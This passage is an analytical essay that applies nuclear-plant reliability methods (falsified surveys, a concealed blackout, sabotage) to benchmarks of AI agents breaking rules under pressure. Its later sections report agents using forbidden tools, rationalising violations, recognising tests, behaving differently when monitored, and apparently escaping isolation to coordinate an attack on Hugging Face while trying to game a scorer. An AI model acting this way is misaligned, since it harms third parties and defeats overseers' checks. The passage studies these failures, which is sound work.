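| 0.01 | 0.0130 | 0.0103 | 1.3 times |
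| 0.03 | 0.0329 | 0.0303 | 1.1 times |

Even one hidden skip in a thousand removes most of the credit for the check, and a more careful checker would not restore it. If the checker in the third row missed only one honest error in a hundred, the failures after the check would fall from 0.0013 to 0.00103, because hidden skips make up more than three-quarters of them.

A person can defeat a check without falsifying a record by choosing times when nobody is watching. Suppose a manager at Rancho Seco had watched Technician C do 30 surveys on the day shift and found nothing wrong. A standard calculation would put the technician's failure rate below about 10%, with 95% confidence. On nights and weekends, his failure rate was close to 100%. The calculation assumes that the watched surveys were like the others, which is reasonable for honest errors but not when the technician chooses when to fail.

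Random audits catch repeated violations more reliably than single acts. If a supervisor compares a random 5% of rounds with the door records, and the comparison always reveals a skipped round, someone who skips one round has a 95% chance of going undetected. For someone who skips 60 rounds, the chance is 0.95 to the power of 60, or about 5%. A plant could therefore justify some recovery credit against operators who skip rounds regularly, provided that nobody can predict which rounds the supervisor will pick. The audit would offer almost no protection against someone who intends to act once.

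### Checks that do not depend on the person's word

What matters most for d is whether the checker has any evidence that the person being checked did not supply:

| Check | Source of the evidence | What can still get past it |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the completed form | The person who signed it | Any invented entry |
| Measuring the area again | The plant itself | A skipped survey, if conditions have not changed |
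| Door records | The card reader | Someone who goes in but does not look |
| Time between entry and exit | The card reader | Someone who goes in and waits |
| Radiation dose | The badge the person wears | A skipped survey where there is little radiation |
| A colleague who comes along | The colleague | Two people who agree to skip it |

Measuring again, which looks like the most thorough of these checks, would not have exposed the falsified surveys at Rancho Seco. When the plant resurveyed the areas that the three fastest technicians had covered, the radiation levels were consistent with their earlier reports. Conditions there seldom changed, so a technician could write down plausible numbers without going to look. Those numbers would be inaccurate only when something went wrong, which is what the survey is meant to detect.

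Door records are better evidence, but they have gaps. Technician C did go into the area, so a supervisor who checked only for an entry would have passed him. At Seabrook, the investigators could use only areas that people had to enter and leave by a single door. Door records also worked partly because the operators didn't expect anyone to compare them with the logs. Seabrook began comparing them every day, so an operator who wanted to avoid the work would now know to open the door first.

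Some groups at Seabrook already worked under stronger checks. Fire patrols plugged a device into a station at each location, which electronically recorded more than 99% of their checks during normal operation. Maintenance staff usually worked in pairs or groups, so falsifying a record would have required people to collude. New Hampshire Yankee's review team found no similar problem in these groups. This suggests that stronger checks may reduce falsification, although the team looked less closely at these groups than at the auxiliary operators.

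*Summary Report by the Executive Director Nuclear Production Regarding AO Performance Concerns* (Drawbridge, 1992) reports that the company disciplined 13 people, four of whom left, and that three reactor operators lost their licences. Drawbridge writes that no reasonable management measure can stop a person who is predisposed not to do the job properly. That seems too pessimistic for skipped rounds, given his own company's fire patrols, but it may be closer to the truth for someone who wants to do damage.

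### The blackout that Kori 1 did not report

Independent records help only if the people who read them want the truth known. At Kori 1, a South Korean reactor, the senior staff were hiding it.

On 9 February 2012, the reactor was shut down for refuelling and was drawing power from one of three grid connections, while the other two were under maintenance. World Nuclear News' *Power shortage prompts Kori 1 restart* reports that a worker who was not following procedure accidentally broke the remaining connection. One emergency diesel generator was also under maintenance, and the second failed to start. According to Laka's *Loss of shutdown cooling due to station blackout during refueling outage*, the second generator's air start system had failed. A third generator was available, but somebody had to start it by hand.

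The plant had no power for 12 minutes. The reactor's cooling water warmed from 36.9 to 58.3°C, according to Takano, writing for a Japanese anti-nuclear group. Nobody was hurt and the fuel was not damaged, but the staff had been unable to cool the reactor.

They did not tell the regulator, and the blackout came to light only in March. Eco-Business' *IAEA to conduct inspection of Gori-1 blackout* reports that senior engineers had covered it up for more than a month. World Nuclear News' *Safety culture questions after loss of power at Kori 1* (2012) reports that the plant's manager lost his job and its owner faced prosecution. The International Atomic Energy Agency sent a team of experts in June, at the owner's request. The team attributed part of the problem to "leadership failures in communication and reporting", according to Eco-Business' *IAEA gives green light to Kori nuclear reactor*.

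Human reliability analysis handles events like the blackout itself fairly well. It involved an error during a test, a generator that failed on demand and a maintenance schedule that left little in reserve. The cover-up affects the analysis differently, because analysts estimate error probabilities partly from reported events. If plants conceal one in ten minor faults, the estimated rate is 10% too low, but if a plant conceals its only blackout, its record shows none. Concealment probably distorts the rates of serious events the most, because they are rarer and more embarrassing.

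### The sabotage at Doel 4

Somebody at Doel 4, a Belgian reactor near Antwerp, evidently wanted to damage the plant, whereas Technician C and the managers at Kori had something to hide but no apparent wish to cause damage.

On 5 August 2014, someone opened a valve in the non-nuclear part of Doel 4, and about 65,000 litres of lubricating oil drained from the steam turbine. The valve was meant to let staff empty the oil into an underground tank in case of fire. The turbine kept spinning without enough oil and was severely damaged, and the reactor shut down automatically. No radiation escaped. Electrabel, which ran the plant, concluded that the valve had been opened deliberately.

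The reactor did not restart until December. Published estimates of the cost range from about $100 million to $200 million. Belgian federal prosecutors investigated, but no charge has become public. It is not known who the culprit was, or whether the aim was to endanger people, hurt the company or settle a grievance. The culprit was very probably an insider, since outsiders could not easily reach the valve.

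The door records that caught the operators at Seabrook are much less useful in a case like this. They can reveal a skipped round because the operator is missing from a place where he should have been. But an insider who opens a valve may well have been authorized to be in the room, along with many colleagues, and door records don't show which of them opened it. A camera pointed at the valve might have shown who did, and Electrabel afterwards installed more cameras and tightened access.

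The plant's safety systems worked as intended. A risk study could include the event as a loss of turbine oil followed by a shutdown, and might reasonably estimate the chance of a leak or a mistaken valve operation. But it would have no basis for estimating the chance that someone drains the oil on purpose, because one known case at one plant gives almost no information about how often that happens.

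### Setting the probability of an attack to 1

Specialists in physical security have a standard way around this problem. Mary Lynn Garcia of Sandia, the laboratory where Swain developed THERP, explains it in *The Design and Evaluation of Physical Protection Systems*. The full formula for risk is:

risk = P(attack) × (1 − P(defences stop it)) × consequences

Analysts often set the first term, the probability of an attack, to 1 because they have no good way of estimating it. The result is a conditional risk, the expected loss if somebody attacks. To get the chance that the defences stop an attack, analysts multiply the chance that guards reach the attackers in time by the chance that the guards then defeat them. If these are 0.9 and 0.8, the defences stop 72% of attacks and the other 28% succeed.

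The 28% is useful for comparing two fences or two guard schedules, but it is not a frequency. To add it to the accident frequencies in a probabilistic risk assessment, an analyst would also need to estimate how often attacks occur. An attack would succeed about once in 3,600 years if attacks occurred once in a thousand years, and about once in 36 years if they occurred once in ten.

The formula fits insiders less well. Guards have no reason to stop an employee on the way to work, so their chance of interrupting the act in time can be close to zero. On the day of the Doel sabotage, the conditional risk from a person with the right access card was apparently close to 1.

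Human reliability analysis applies again at this stage, but to the defenders. In *Human Reliability Assessment for Physical Security*, Rownak, Olatubosun and colleagues (2022) look at how to adapt THERP, SPAR-H and other methods to guards who have to assess an alarm, call for help and stop the attackers, and to reactor operators who have to connect portable pumps after attackers have wrecked the installed ones. They suggest adding a stress level above "extreme" and allowing for people who freeze. They do not assess how reliably the attackers carry out their actions.

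The motive for the study is partly financial. Guards and other security staff make up about 20% of the workforce at an American nuclear plant, and a better estimate of how well they perform might show that a plant could manage with fewer. The study does not yet include error probabilities for people under attack.

One of the methods they review gives the chance that a crew has not responded by time T:

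P(no response by T) = 1 − Φ(ln(T ÷ T½) ÷ σ)

Here T½ is the median response time, σ describes how much response times vary, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Suppose that guards have a median response time of two minutes and σ is 0.5. They fail to respond in time with probability 0.014 if they have six minutes, 0.083 if they have four and 0.5 if they have two. In a reactor accident, the time available depends on things like how fast the water boils away. In an attack, it depends partly on the attackers, who can look for a quicker way in, so even a completely honest guard does not have a fixed failure rate.

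The guards' records may be false too. NRC's *Conviction for Falsification of Security Training Records* (1987) describes the conviction of two former employees of a security contractor at the Limerick plant in Pennsylvania. A plant that estimates guard performance from such records is relying on the guards' own account, much as Seabrook relied on its operators' forms.

### Can anyone estimate the probability of an attack?

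Some analysts do try to estimate the probability of deliberate acts. The U.S. Department of Homeland Security used event trees with expert estimates to assess the risk of bioterrorism, and a committee of the National Academies criticised its method. Gerald Brown and Louis Anthony Cox argued more broadly against such estimates in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts* (2011).

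They argue that, unlike pumps and valves, attackers look for information and compare their options before they act. An attacker may also respond to defences added because of the analysis. Suppose a site has two entrances, and experts think attackers will choose the north one 80% of the time. An attack succeeds 10% of the time at an entrance with all the guards, 90% at one with none, and 40% at either entrance if the guards are split evenly.

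| Where the guards are | Success rate the analyst predicts | Success rate if attackers see the guards first |
|---|---|---|
| All at the north entrance | 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 26% | 90% |
| Split evenly | 40% | 40% |

The analyst would recommend putting every guard at the north entrance, which would be the worse choice against attackers who looked at where the guards were before choosing an entrance. The 80% might still have been a good estimate of what attackers intended before the guards moved.

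Brown and Cox add that the estimates can mislead even when the experts are unbiased and well calibrated, because the attacker may know something they don't. Suppose a site has ten doors, each with an independent 10% chance of being unlocked on a given day. An expert who estimates 10% for each door is right, but an insider who knows which doors are unlocked will find at least one on 65% of days. Brown and Cox recommend defences that work reasonably well against many possible attackers, as the even split does, instead of defences that are best for one set of probabilities.

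Setting the probability of an attack to 1 avoids the worst of this, but it treats every imaginable attack as certain. A government with a limited budget has to decide between guarding reactors, airports and water supplies, and a list of conditional risks does not show how likely each attack is. If the government ignores likelihood, it is in effect treating a truck bomb and a stolen nuclear weapon as equally probable.

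This is much of the case for continuing to estimate. In *Probabilistic Risk Analysis and Terrorism Risk* (2010), Ezell, Bennett and colleagues defend a role for probabilistic methods but accept that no single method is likely to be enough. Analysts can also use game theory to make the probability of each attack depend on the defences, so that moving the guards to the north entrance raises the estimated chance of an attack at the south one. That answers the first example fairly well. It helps less with the second, because an analyst can't model a secret that only the attacker knows. It also requires assumptions about what the attacker wants. Investigators at Doel have had access to the plant, the staff and the damaged turbine, but they have not publicly established what the saboteur wanted.

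The two approaches suit different decisions. A plant manager deciding whether a valve needs a camera can assume that somebody will try to open it and ask whether the camera would help. To decide whether the camera is worth more than a new diesel generator, the manager also needs to estimate how often anyone will try. The best available estimate is probably a rough range, wide enough to reflect how little is known.

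## Experiments that put AI agents under pressure to break rules

Researchers can estimate how often an AI agent would break a rule by giving it the same opportunity thousands of times and changing one condition at a time. They cannot rerun the day of the Doel 4 sabotage to count how often one of the staff would open the valve. *PropensityBench* (Sehwag, Shabihi and colleagues, 2025) ran repeated tests of this kind on twelve language models that had simulated access to dangerous tools.

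### A permitted tool that always fails

The benchmark has 979 scenarios about cybersecurity, biosecurity, chemical security and "self-proliferation", which includes an agent copying itself or dominating other agents. In each scenario, the agent has a task, such as getting access to some logs, and two tools that are supposed to do it. The agent is allowed to use one tool, but its instructions prohibit the other by name and describe the harm it would cause.

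Every correct call to the permitted tool returns an error and an explanation that the fault is in the system behind the tool. The forbidden tool works immediately, so an agent can finish the job only by breaking the rule. To comply, it must keep trying the permitted tool or give up.

After the opening round, the agent receives up to 12 messages urging it to finish, each stronger than the last. The senders range from automated notices to board members. Sehwag and colleagues wrote six sets of messages for each scenario, one for each kind of pressure, which makes 5,874 tasks. The agent can take up to 12 steps in each round, and the test ends as soon as it uses the forbidden tool. Its score is the share of tasks in which it does so at any point:

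| Model | No pressure | Under pressure | Under pressure, forbidden tool has a harmless name |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o3 | 2.2% | 10.5% | 40.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 3.6% | 12.2% | 47.1% |
| OpenAI o4-mini | 7.8% | 15.8% | 59.3% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 4.9% | 22.9% | 48.5% |
| OpenAI o3-mini | 15.6% | 33.2% | 50.8% |
| GPT-4o | 4.7% | 46.1% | 61.4% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 11.9% | 55.4% | 61.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 37.6% | 66.5% | 83.7% |
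| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 36.5% | 68.0% | 74.6% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 57.8% | 75.2% | 80.0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 3.7% | 77.8% | 78.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 37.1% | 79.0% | 84.3% |

Newer models have superseded all twelve, so the table is more useful as evidence about the method than about current systems.

When Sehwag and colleagues asked the models whether they were allowed to use the forbidden tool, the models answered no in more than 99% of scenarios. Most of these failures therefore look more like violations than mistakes.

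The last column is harder to classify. Giving the tool a harmless name raised o4-mini's score from 15.8% to 59.3%, although the tool did the same thing and the instructions still warned against it. In one scenario, the name changed from forcing "privilege escalation" to enabling "direct log access mode". Sehwag and colleagues conclude that models rely on alarming words instead of working out the consequences. Some agents may also have failed to connect the harmless name with the warning, which would be closer to an honest error.

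### How much of the rise comes from pressure

Sehwag and colleagues attribute the rise between the first two columns to pressure, but the agents under pressure also had more chances to break the rule. The figure without pressure reflects only the original request, while the figure under pressure covers up to 13 rounds. An agent that gives up still receives the next message, and using the forbidden tool once in any round counts as a failure.

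Suppose that the messages had no effect, and that an agent had the same independent chance z of using the forbidden tool in each round. Its score would be:

score = 1 − (1 − z)¹³

| Model | No pressure (z) | Score from 13 equal chances | Actual score |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o3 | 2.2% | 25% | 10.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 3.6% | 38% | 12.2% |
| GPT-4o | 4.7% | 47% | 46.1% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 3.7% | 39% | 77.8% |

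Of the twelve models, only Gemini 2.0 Flash scored higher than this calculation predicts. The calculation exaggerates the effect of extra chances, since an agent that refuses once in a scenario will probably refuse again. Pressure may still explain much of the rise. GPT-4o, for example, made more than 90% of its forbidden calls immediately after a pressure message. But each message also repeated the request to finish the job, so a better comparison would be an agent that received 12 neutral reminders.

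### A flight booked against the rules

Jiang and Tang (2026), in *Why Agents Compromise Safety Under Pressure*, study what happens when an agent gradually discovers that it cannot both finish its task and follow the rules. In one example, a user urgently needs to reach Tokyo by 09:00, but the agent may not book flights. It searches the trains, finds that the fastest arrives five hours late, and books a flight "as an exception". When the request was not urgent, the agent also found no permitted way to finish the task, but it apologized and refused.

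Researchers first made travel-planning tasks longer than fifty steps or gave the agents unreliable tools. Either change reduced the share of requirements that the agents' plans met. In three existing benchmarks and a medical scenario, the researchers then added rules that conflicted with the user's goal. Some tasks could not be completed without breaking a rule, and the researchers counted a justified refusal of those tasks as a success.

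The adherence figures below are the share of applicable rules that the agent followed, averaged over its steps:

| Model | Adherence, low pressure | Adherence, high pressure | Goal success, low pressure | Goal success, high pressure | Rationalisation score (0 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 42.6% | 32.2% | 13.1% | 9.2% | 1.6 |
| Qwen3-32B | 45.8% | 32.8% | 12.2% | 11.6% | 3.2 |
| Llama 3 70B | 43.1% | 39.7% | 48.1% | 50.0% | 3.5 |
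| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69.2% | 46.8% | 66.3% | 58.5% | 4.4 |
| GPT-4o | 71.1% | 54.5% | 60.9% | 69.0% | 4.6 |

All five models followed fewer rules under high pressure. Even under low pressure, the best model failed 29% of the checks. These failures include both deliberate violations and cases where the agent lost track of a rule, so the rates don't measure how prone the models are to breaking rules on purpose.

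Jiang and Tang argue that agents trade safety for success. This fits GPT-4o, which reached its goal more often under pressure, and Llama 3, which did so slightly more often. Under pressure, the other three models followed fewer rules and reached their goals less often.

The rationalisation score measures how far an agent's written reasoning acknowledges a rule and then argues for overriding it. The more capable models scored higher, and Jiang and Tang conclude that advanced reasoning accelerates the decline in adherence. The evidence is thin, since there are only five models and Llama 3 had the smallest drop in adherence despite a middling score. GPT-4o did the scoring and gave itself the highest mark, a risk of bias that Jiang and Tang acknowledge. They also asked two models to criticise their own plans before acting. With this step, GPT-4o's adherence fell slightly more under pressure than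 it had without it, while Qwen3-32B's fell slightly less.

Sehwag and colleagues found almost no correlation (about 0.10) between a model's general ability and its score. Together, the two studies suggest that stronger models write better excuses when they break a rule, but not that they break rules more often.

The figures also show the earlier problem with multipliers. Pressure raised the share of failed checks by a factor of 1.6 for GPT-4o and 1.2 for Qwen3-8B. If both models had simply chosen to break an extra share of the rules, that share would be almost the same, at 23% for GPT-4o and 24% for Qwen3-8B.

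### Newer models with a proper way to finish

In *Instrumental Choices*, Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026) tested ten newer models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Their seven tasks resemble ordinary computer work. In one, an agent has to keep a cloud service running on too small a budget. It can cut the service's resource use and request more money, or take credits from another team without the approval the finance rules require.

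They varied one condition at a time and ran each combination of model, task and condition three times. Their totals and reported differences give these counts:

| Condition | Runs in which the agent took the shortcut, out of 210 |
|---|---|
| Shortcut forbidden, official route works | 4 |
| Same, and the agent is being watched | 6 |
| Same, but the rule is vague | 14 |
| Same, but success is critical | 4 |
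| Same, with critical success described in existential terms | 3 |
| Shortcut permitted and useful | 17 |
| Shortcut permitted but useless | 1 |
| Shortcut forbidden, official route blocked | 37 |

Agents took the shortcut in 86 of 1,680 runs (5.1%). They had permission in 18 of those 86 runs, so not all 86 were violations.

Blocking the official route had by far the largest effect, raising the rate from 1.9% to 17.6%. Describing success as critical had no effect. This is some evidence that verbal pressure matters less than whether a compliant route exists. In another test, *SysAdmin* (2026), GPT-5.2 completed more tasks under combined pressures that included a threat of termination, but it also exploited loopholes most often in that condition. With only ten runs per condition, a single difference like this could be due to chance.

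Gemini 3 Flash took the shortcut in 17.3% of runs and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 16.7%, while GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 never did. With no cases in 168 runs, the 95% upper limit on a model's average rate is about 1.8%. But the official route was blocked in only 21 of those runs, and the upper limit for that situation is 13%. Both limits may be too low because they treat the runs as independent, although the runs come from only seven tasks.

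Much of the difference between 79.0% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 16.7% for Gemini 3.1 Pro may come from the situations the two studies chose, so the figures don't show that the newer model is much safer. When Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues reran the three tasks with the highest rates on their two Gemini models, with the official route blocked, the agents took the shortcut in 13 of 18 runs (72%).

### Conditions that hinder the agent and conditions that tempt it

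Human reliability analysts would sort the six kinds of pressure in PropensityBench into different categories:

| Pressure | What the strongest messages describe | Closest human equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Less than an hour left | Performance shaping factor |
| Lack of resources | Hardly any computing power and mostly unreliable data | Performance shaping factor |
| Money | A company close to bankruptcy | Greater benefit from finishing |
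| Self-preservation | Almost certain replacement of the agent | Personal loss from failing |
| Power | Near-total authority over the organisation | Personal gain from finishing |
| Less oversight | A 0.01% chance of detection | Fewer inspections |

The first two rows are less like human performance shaping factors than they look. An operator who is short of time has less time to think, but an agent that reads about a shortage of computing power still runs on the same computers as before. All six kinds of message therefore work mainly as reasons to use the forbidden tool. Jiang and Tang's longer tasks and unreliable tools are closer to true performance shaping factors, because they make the work harder.

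Some experiments on incentives produced results similar to those with humans. In *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (2026), twelve models acting as purchasing chatbots often broke environmental rules to save money or under social pressure. Stating the penalty could increase violations by turning a legal duty into a cost-benefit calculation. Von der Heyde's students also broke the rule most often when they knew the exact odds of an inspection.

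Ruan, Nair and colleagues (2026) found in *SchemeArena* that an explicit long-term goal did more than any other condition to make agents pursue hidden aims. Pressure often changed an agent's written reasoning without changing its actions. Monitoring only their actions made several models misbehave more, so it is unsafe to assume that agents respond to supervision as the inspected students did.

### A rate for one kind of situation

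Sehwag and colleagues built an error-forcing context by making the permitted tool fail. Unlike ATHEANA's operators, the agents are not misled about what is right, so they are more like the shunters with the short couplings.

Scale AI, which helped develop the benchmark, describes this choice as revealing agents' "true inclinations". That claims too much, because agents' behaviour under pressure doesn't show how often they break rules in ordinary use. Similarly, watching shunters only when the couplings were short would not show how often they stood between the wagons on an average day.

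The 79.0% for Gemini 2.5 Pro is likewise conditional on the context, so it belongs in the right-hand factor of the earlier context equation. If an agent encounters a permanently broken tool and a working forbidden one in one task in 10,000, that context adds 0.000079 to its overall failure rate. At one task in ten, it adds 0.079. The benchmark doesn't measure this frequency, which has to come from records of the agent's real work.

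An analyst also needs the rate when the official route works, which Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues measured. Suppose that the route is blocked in one task in a hundred:

| Context | P(context) | P(shortcut, given the context) | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official route blocked | 0.01 | 0.176 | 0.0018 |
| Official route works | 0.99 | 0.019 | 0.0189 |
| Total | 1 | | 0.0206 |

More than nine-tenths of the total here comes from tasks that the agent could have finished properly, so a test that always blocked the proper route would miss most of the problem. The 1.9% is based on only four cases, so the result is rough. But Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* also reports that agents in some runs at Britain's AI Security Institute exceeded their instructions even when they could have completed the task as intended.

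Even this total is conditional, because every task contained a usable shortcut and many real tasks do not. SchemeArena's rates come from a narrower selection, since Ruan and colleagues kept a scenario only if at least one model had misbehaved in it.

### Whether the scenarios are too artificial

Critics can reasonably object that the scenarios are unrealistic, because no real office has a permitted tool that always fails and messages that grow more desperate each time. Sehwag and colleagues used language models to write their scenarios, then had 54 reviewers check them and removed any the reviewers found incoherent, but a coherent scenario can still be unrealistic. Reviewers of SchemeArena's scenarios rated the plausibility of the settings at 3.83 out of 4, but gave only 2.70 for whether the agent could actually do the task.

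One remedy is to base scenarios on real events, as *DiscernBench* (Sheshanarayana and Magar, 2026) did with reports of accidents and emergencies. Each of its 600 scenarios had four versions of a request: neutral, urgent, backed by authority, and backed by what others were doing. The agent had to comply, refuse or refer the decision to someone else. Eight models were tested and, depending on the model, the answer changed with the wording in 12% to 22% of scenarios. But the most consistent model was right only 44% of the time, and the agents did not have to carry out the answers they chose.

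The objection about forced choices is partly a matter of interpretation. People sometimes can't finish a job without breaking a rule, and a safety engineer would want to know what an agent does in that situation. In PropensityBench, GPT-4o gave up in 52% of rounds. A test that accepted the first refusal would probably have given it a better score, and might be a fairer model of an employer who does the same.

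Experimenters can also change an agent's situation to see what affects its behavior, which was much harder to do with crews at a real plant. When Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues reran the blocked Gemini tasks with a reminder of the policy, shortcuts fell from 13 of 18 to four. Putting the policy limit in the prompt, or giving the agent an approved way to report that it was stuck, had the same effect.

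AI agents are also easy to test repeatedly. The Halden study had 48 runs in total, whereas Sehwag and colleagues put each model through thousands of tasks three times. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 79.0%, with a standard deviation of only 0.6 percentage points. Repeated runs could also show whether an agent fails half the time in every scenario or always fails in half of them, a question the Halden study left open.

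The rate varies little between runs of the same scenarios, but this is weak evidence of how it would change in other situations. Renaming one tool raised o4-mini's score by 43.5 points, about seventy times the variation between Gemini 2.5 Pro's runs. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues found that three of their seven tasks produced 73 of the 86 shortcuts. Their two Gemini models took the shortcut 14.8 points more often than the others, but the 95% range for this difference is 5.2 to 26.6 points when they allow for the choice of tasks. Running the same seven tasks another thousand times would provide little evidence about how often the models would take shortcuts on a new task.

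### Agents that recognise a test

The Halden crews knew about the cameras, and Technician C's surveys were satisfactory on the day shift. An AI agent may also behave differently if it works out that it is being tested. This objection is harder to answer because repeating the test does not help if the agent recognises it every time.

Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues searched their transcripts for signs that the agent recognised it was being tested and found 11 clear cases in 1,680 runs (0.65%). In ten of them, the agent did not take the shortcut. In the other, Gemini 3.1 Pro suspected "a possible red-teaming scenario" (a deliberate attempt to provoke bad behaviour) but took the shortcut anyway. The search could find only cases where the agent had put its recognition into words, so the true number could be much higher.

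If an agent recognises a share r of its tests and always complies in those, its violation rate in the remaining tests is:

rate when it does not recognise the test = measured rate ÷ (1 − r)

If an agent never breaks the rule in tests it recognises, a measured rate of 5% means a true rate of 10% when it recognises half the tests, and 50% when it recognises nine-tenths. The measured rate could also be too high, because an agent that treats a scenario as fiction might use a forbidden tool that it would leave alone on a real system.

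*Evasive Intelligence* (2026) compares the problem to malicious software that detects when analysts are studying it. It recommends running the same task in several environments, with different tools, logging and delays, and checking whether the agent's behaviour changes. It also suggests using a copy of the real system in which irreversible actions have no effect. A difference in behaviour would be good evidence that the agent responds to signs of testing. Matching results would be less informative, because the agent might have recognised all of the environments as tests, or none of them.

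## The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face and how to count failures of one model in many copies

In most of the experiments above, each agent worked alone. In July 2026 OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents on a cybersecurity test, and about 700 of them ended up attacking Hugging Face, a company whose platform hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes the incident mainly to one internal research model, which was running with reduced safeguards.

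OpenAI let three outside researchers spend six days at its offices studying the agents' records. Two came from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is the most detailed account of what the agents did and why.

### What happened

Each agent had to break into a program using one specified flaw and retrieve a piece of data as proof. The instructions ruled out any other way in. But the test's developers estimate that 30% to 40% of the programs cannot be broken into using the specified flaw, so many agents had no permitted way to finish. PropensityBench deliberately creates a similar situation by making the permitted tool always fail, but here it was unintentional.

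OpenAI also meant to keep the agents isolated from one another. On 8 July some of them found a way to leave messages for others, and by 13 July about 1,200 agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files. Most of the 700 agents joined the attack on 11 July. Early on 12 July many agents stopped running, for reasons METR could not establish, and Hugging Face locked out the rest on 13 July.

METR concluded that the agents' main aim was to learn how the automatic scorer worked, and that stealing answers was secondary. They had already worked out how to produce the right answers, but a paper about the test had led them to expect that the scorer would check the record of their work and reject answers obtained improperly. OpenAI had not set up any such check, so the agents could have passed by just submitting the answers.

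The attack therefore began with a mistake about the scorer, but joining it was closer to a violation. Agents often wrote in their reasoning that Hugging Face was outside their task. One of them then wrote, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." METR describes one agent that refused to take part. Between three and six agents considered alerting a human to what other agents were doing, but none tried.

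### Seven hundred out of how many

A failure rate needs a number of opportunities, and there are several candidates:

| What counts as an opportunity | Opportunities | Share that joined the attack |
|---|---|---|
| Every agent that OpenAI launched | Perhaps 20,000 to 90,000 | 0.8% to 3.5% |
| Every agent that used the message board | About 1,200 | 58% |
| Every agent already active on the board for at least four hours before the attack | 533 | Over 90% |
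| Every group of agents that could communicate | 1 | The whole event is one case |

The range in the first row is a guess at what "tens of thousands" means. The third row comes closest to a propensity, because these agents clearly had the chance to join. It is still a poor estimate of what another 533 agents would do next month, because the original agents were all reacting to the same events on the same message board.

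Suppose instead that each of the 1,200 agents had an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of joining. We would expect about one to join. The chance of five or more joining would be under 1%, and the chance of 700 joining would be effectively zero. So either the rate was much higher than 1 in 1,000 or the agents did not decide independently.

The timing suggests that the agents influenced each other. Participation rose from about 20% to over 90% after one agent confirmed that part of the attack worked. Of 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour, 25 cited an assignment from another agent as one of their reasons, and 21 mentioned helping their peers or the group. An AI model sorted these reasons, and METR did not have time to check them carefully. The event is therefore closer to one independent observation than to 700.

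Even an average of 1 in 1,000 is compatible with what happened. If there were 1,000 groups of 1,200 agents, and every agent in one group joined an attack while none in the other groups did, the average would be 1 in 1,000 per agent. But someone who watched 300 of the groups, picked at random, would have a 70% chance of seeing no failures.

### How much 1,200 agents are worth

Survey statisticians have a formula for this problem, because ten people from one household tell them less than ten strangers do:

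effective sample size = n ÷ (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

Here n is the total number of agents and m is the number in each group. The correlation ρ is 0 if agents in a group decide independently and 1 if they always do the same thing. The effective sample size is the number of independent agents that would give an equally precise estimate. For 1,200 agents in one group:

| Correlation (ρ) | Effective sample size |
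|---|---|
| 0 | 1,200 |
| 0.001 | 546 |
| 0.01 | 92 |
| 0.1 | 9.9 |
| 0.5 | 2.0 |
| 1 | 1 |

At a correlation of 0.5, the 1,200 agents provide about as much information as two independent agents. If one of two independent agents had failed, the Bayesian method that the NRC used for the Halden crews would put the failure probability between 0.10 and 0.90. Adding agents to the same group would hardly narrow that range, since even 12,000 would still be equivalent to about two independent agents.

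Nobody knows the real correlation. Estimating it requires several groups, because an analyst has to check whether the groups differ by more than chance would produce. But the table shows that even a correlation of 0.01, which would be hard to notice in a small experiment, reduces the effective sample size by more than nine-tenths.

Splitting the agents into separate groups works better than adding more agents. Twelve groups of 100, with no communication between groups and a correlation of 0.5 within each, would be equivalent to about 24 independent agents. Even 24 is optimistic, because the formula treats the groups as independent although they would all run the same model. OpenAI researchers told METR that the models involved had tended to set up unauthorised message boards since at least May, so separating two groups in July would not have removed a tendency that both already had.

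### Common-cause failure

Reactor engineers have dealt with a similar problem in equipment. A plant may install two pumps so that one can take over if the other fails. If each pump fails once in a hundred demands and the failures are independent, both will fail together once in ten thousand demands. But the pumps may have bearings from the same bad batch, or the same technician may have adjusted both wrongly. Engineers call it a common-cause failure when one cause disables several components. In THERP, dependence runs in sequence from one person's failure to the next, whereas a common cause can affect every component at the same time.

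The simplest way to include it in a risk study is the beta factor, β, which is the share of a component's failures that also take out all its duplicates. If each of k components fails with probability q, then approximately:

P(all fail) = β × q + ((1 − β) × q)ᵏ

With q at 0.01 and β at 0.1, the results are:

| Pumps | All fail, if independent | All fail, with β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.0001 | 0.00108 |
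| 3 | 0.000001 | 0.00100 |
| 4 | 0.00000001 | 0.00100 |

The third and fourth pumps add almost nothing, because the common cause disables them too.

The same calculation applies when a company has one agent do a job and three copies of the same model check it. Suppose each copy would take or approve a forbidden shortcut once in a hundred times. If the copies failed independently, all four would do so once in a hundred million times. If β is 0.5, all four do so once in 200 times, so the three checkers only halve the failure rate of a single agent.

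The beta factor assumes that a common cause makes every component fail, but some of the 1,200 agents did not join the attack. Engineers also have models in which a shock occurs and each component then fails with some probability. In July 2026 the shock was the discovery of a way into Hugging Face, and the probability of joining afterwards was over 0.9 for the agents already on the board. One incident is not enough to estimate how often such shocks occur. The context equation separates the same two quantities, and the incident supplies only the right-hand factor.

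Plants reduce common-cause failures by using different kinds of equipment, such as one pump driven by an electric motor and another by steam. A company could similarly have a different model check its agents. The incident offers only limited support for this approach, because two different OpenAI models took part in the attack. About 95% of the attacking agents ran an internal model, and the other 5% ran GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had released to the public.

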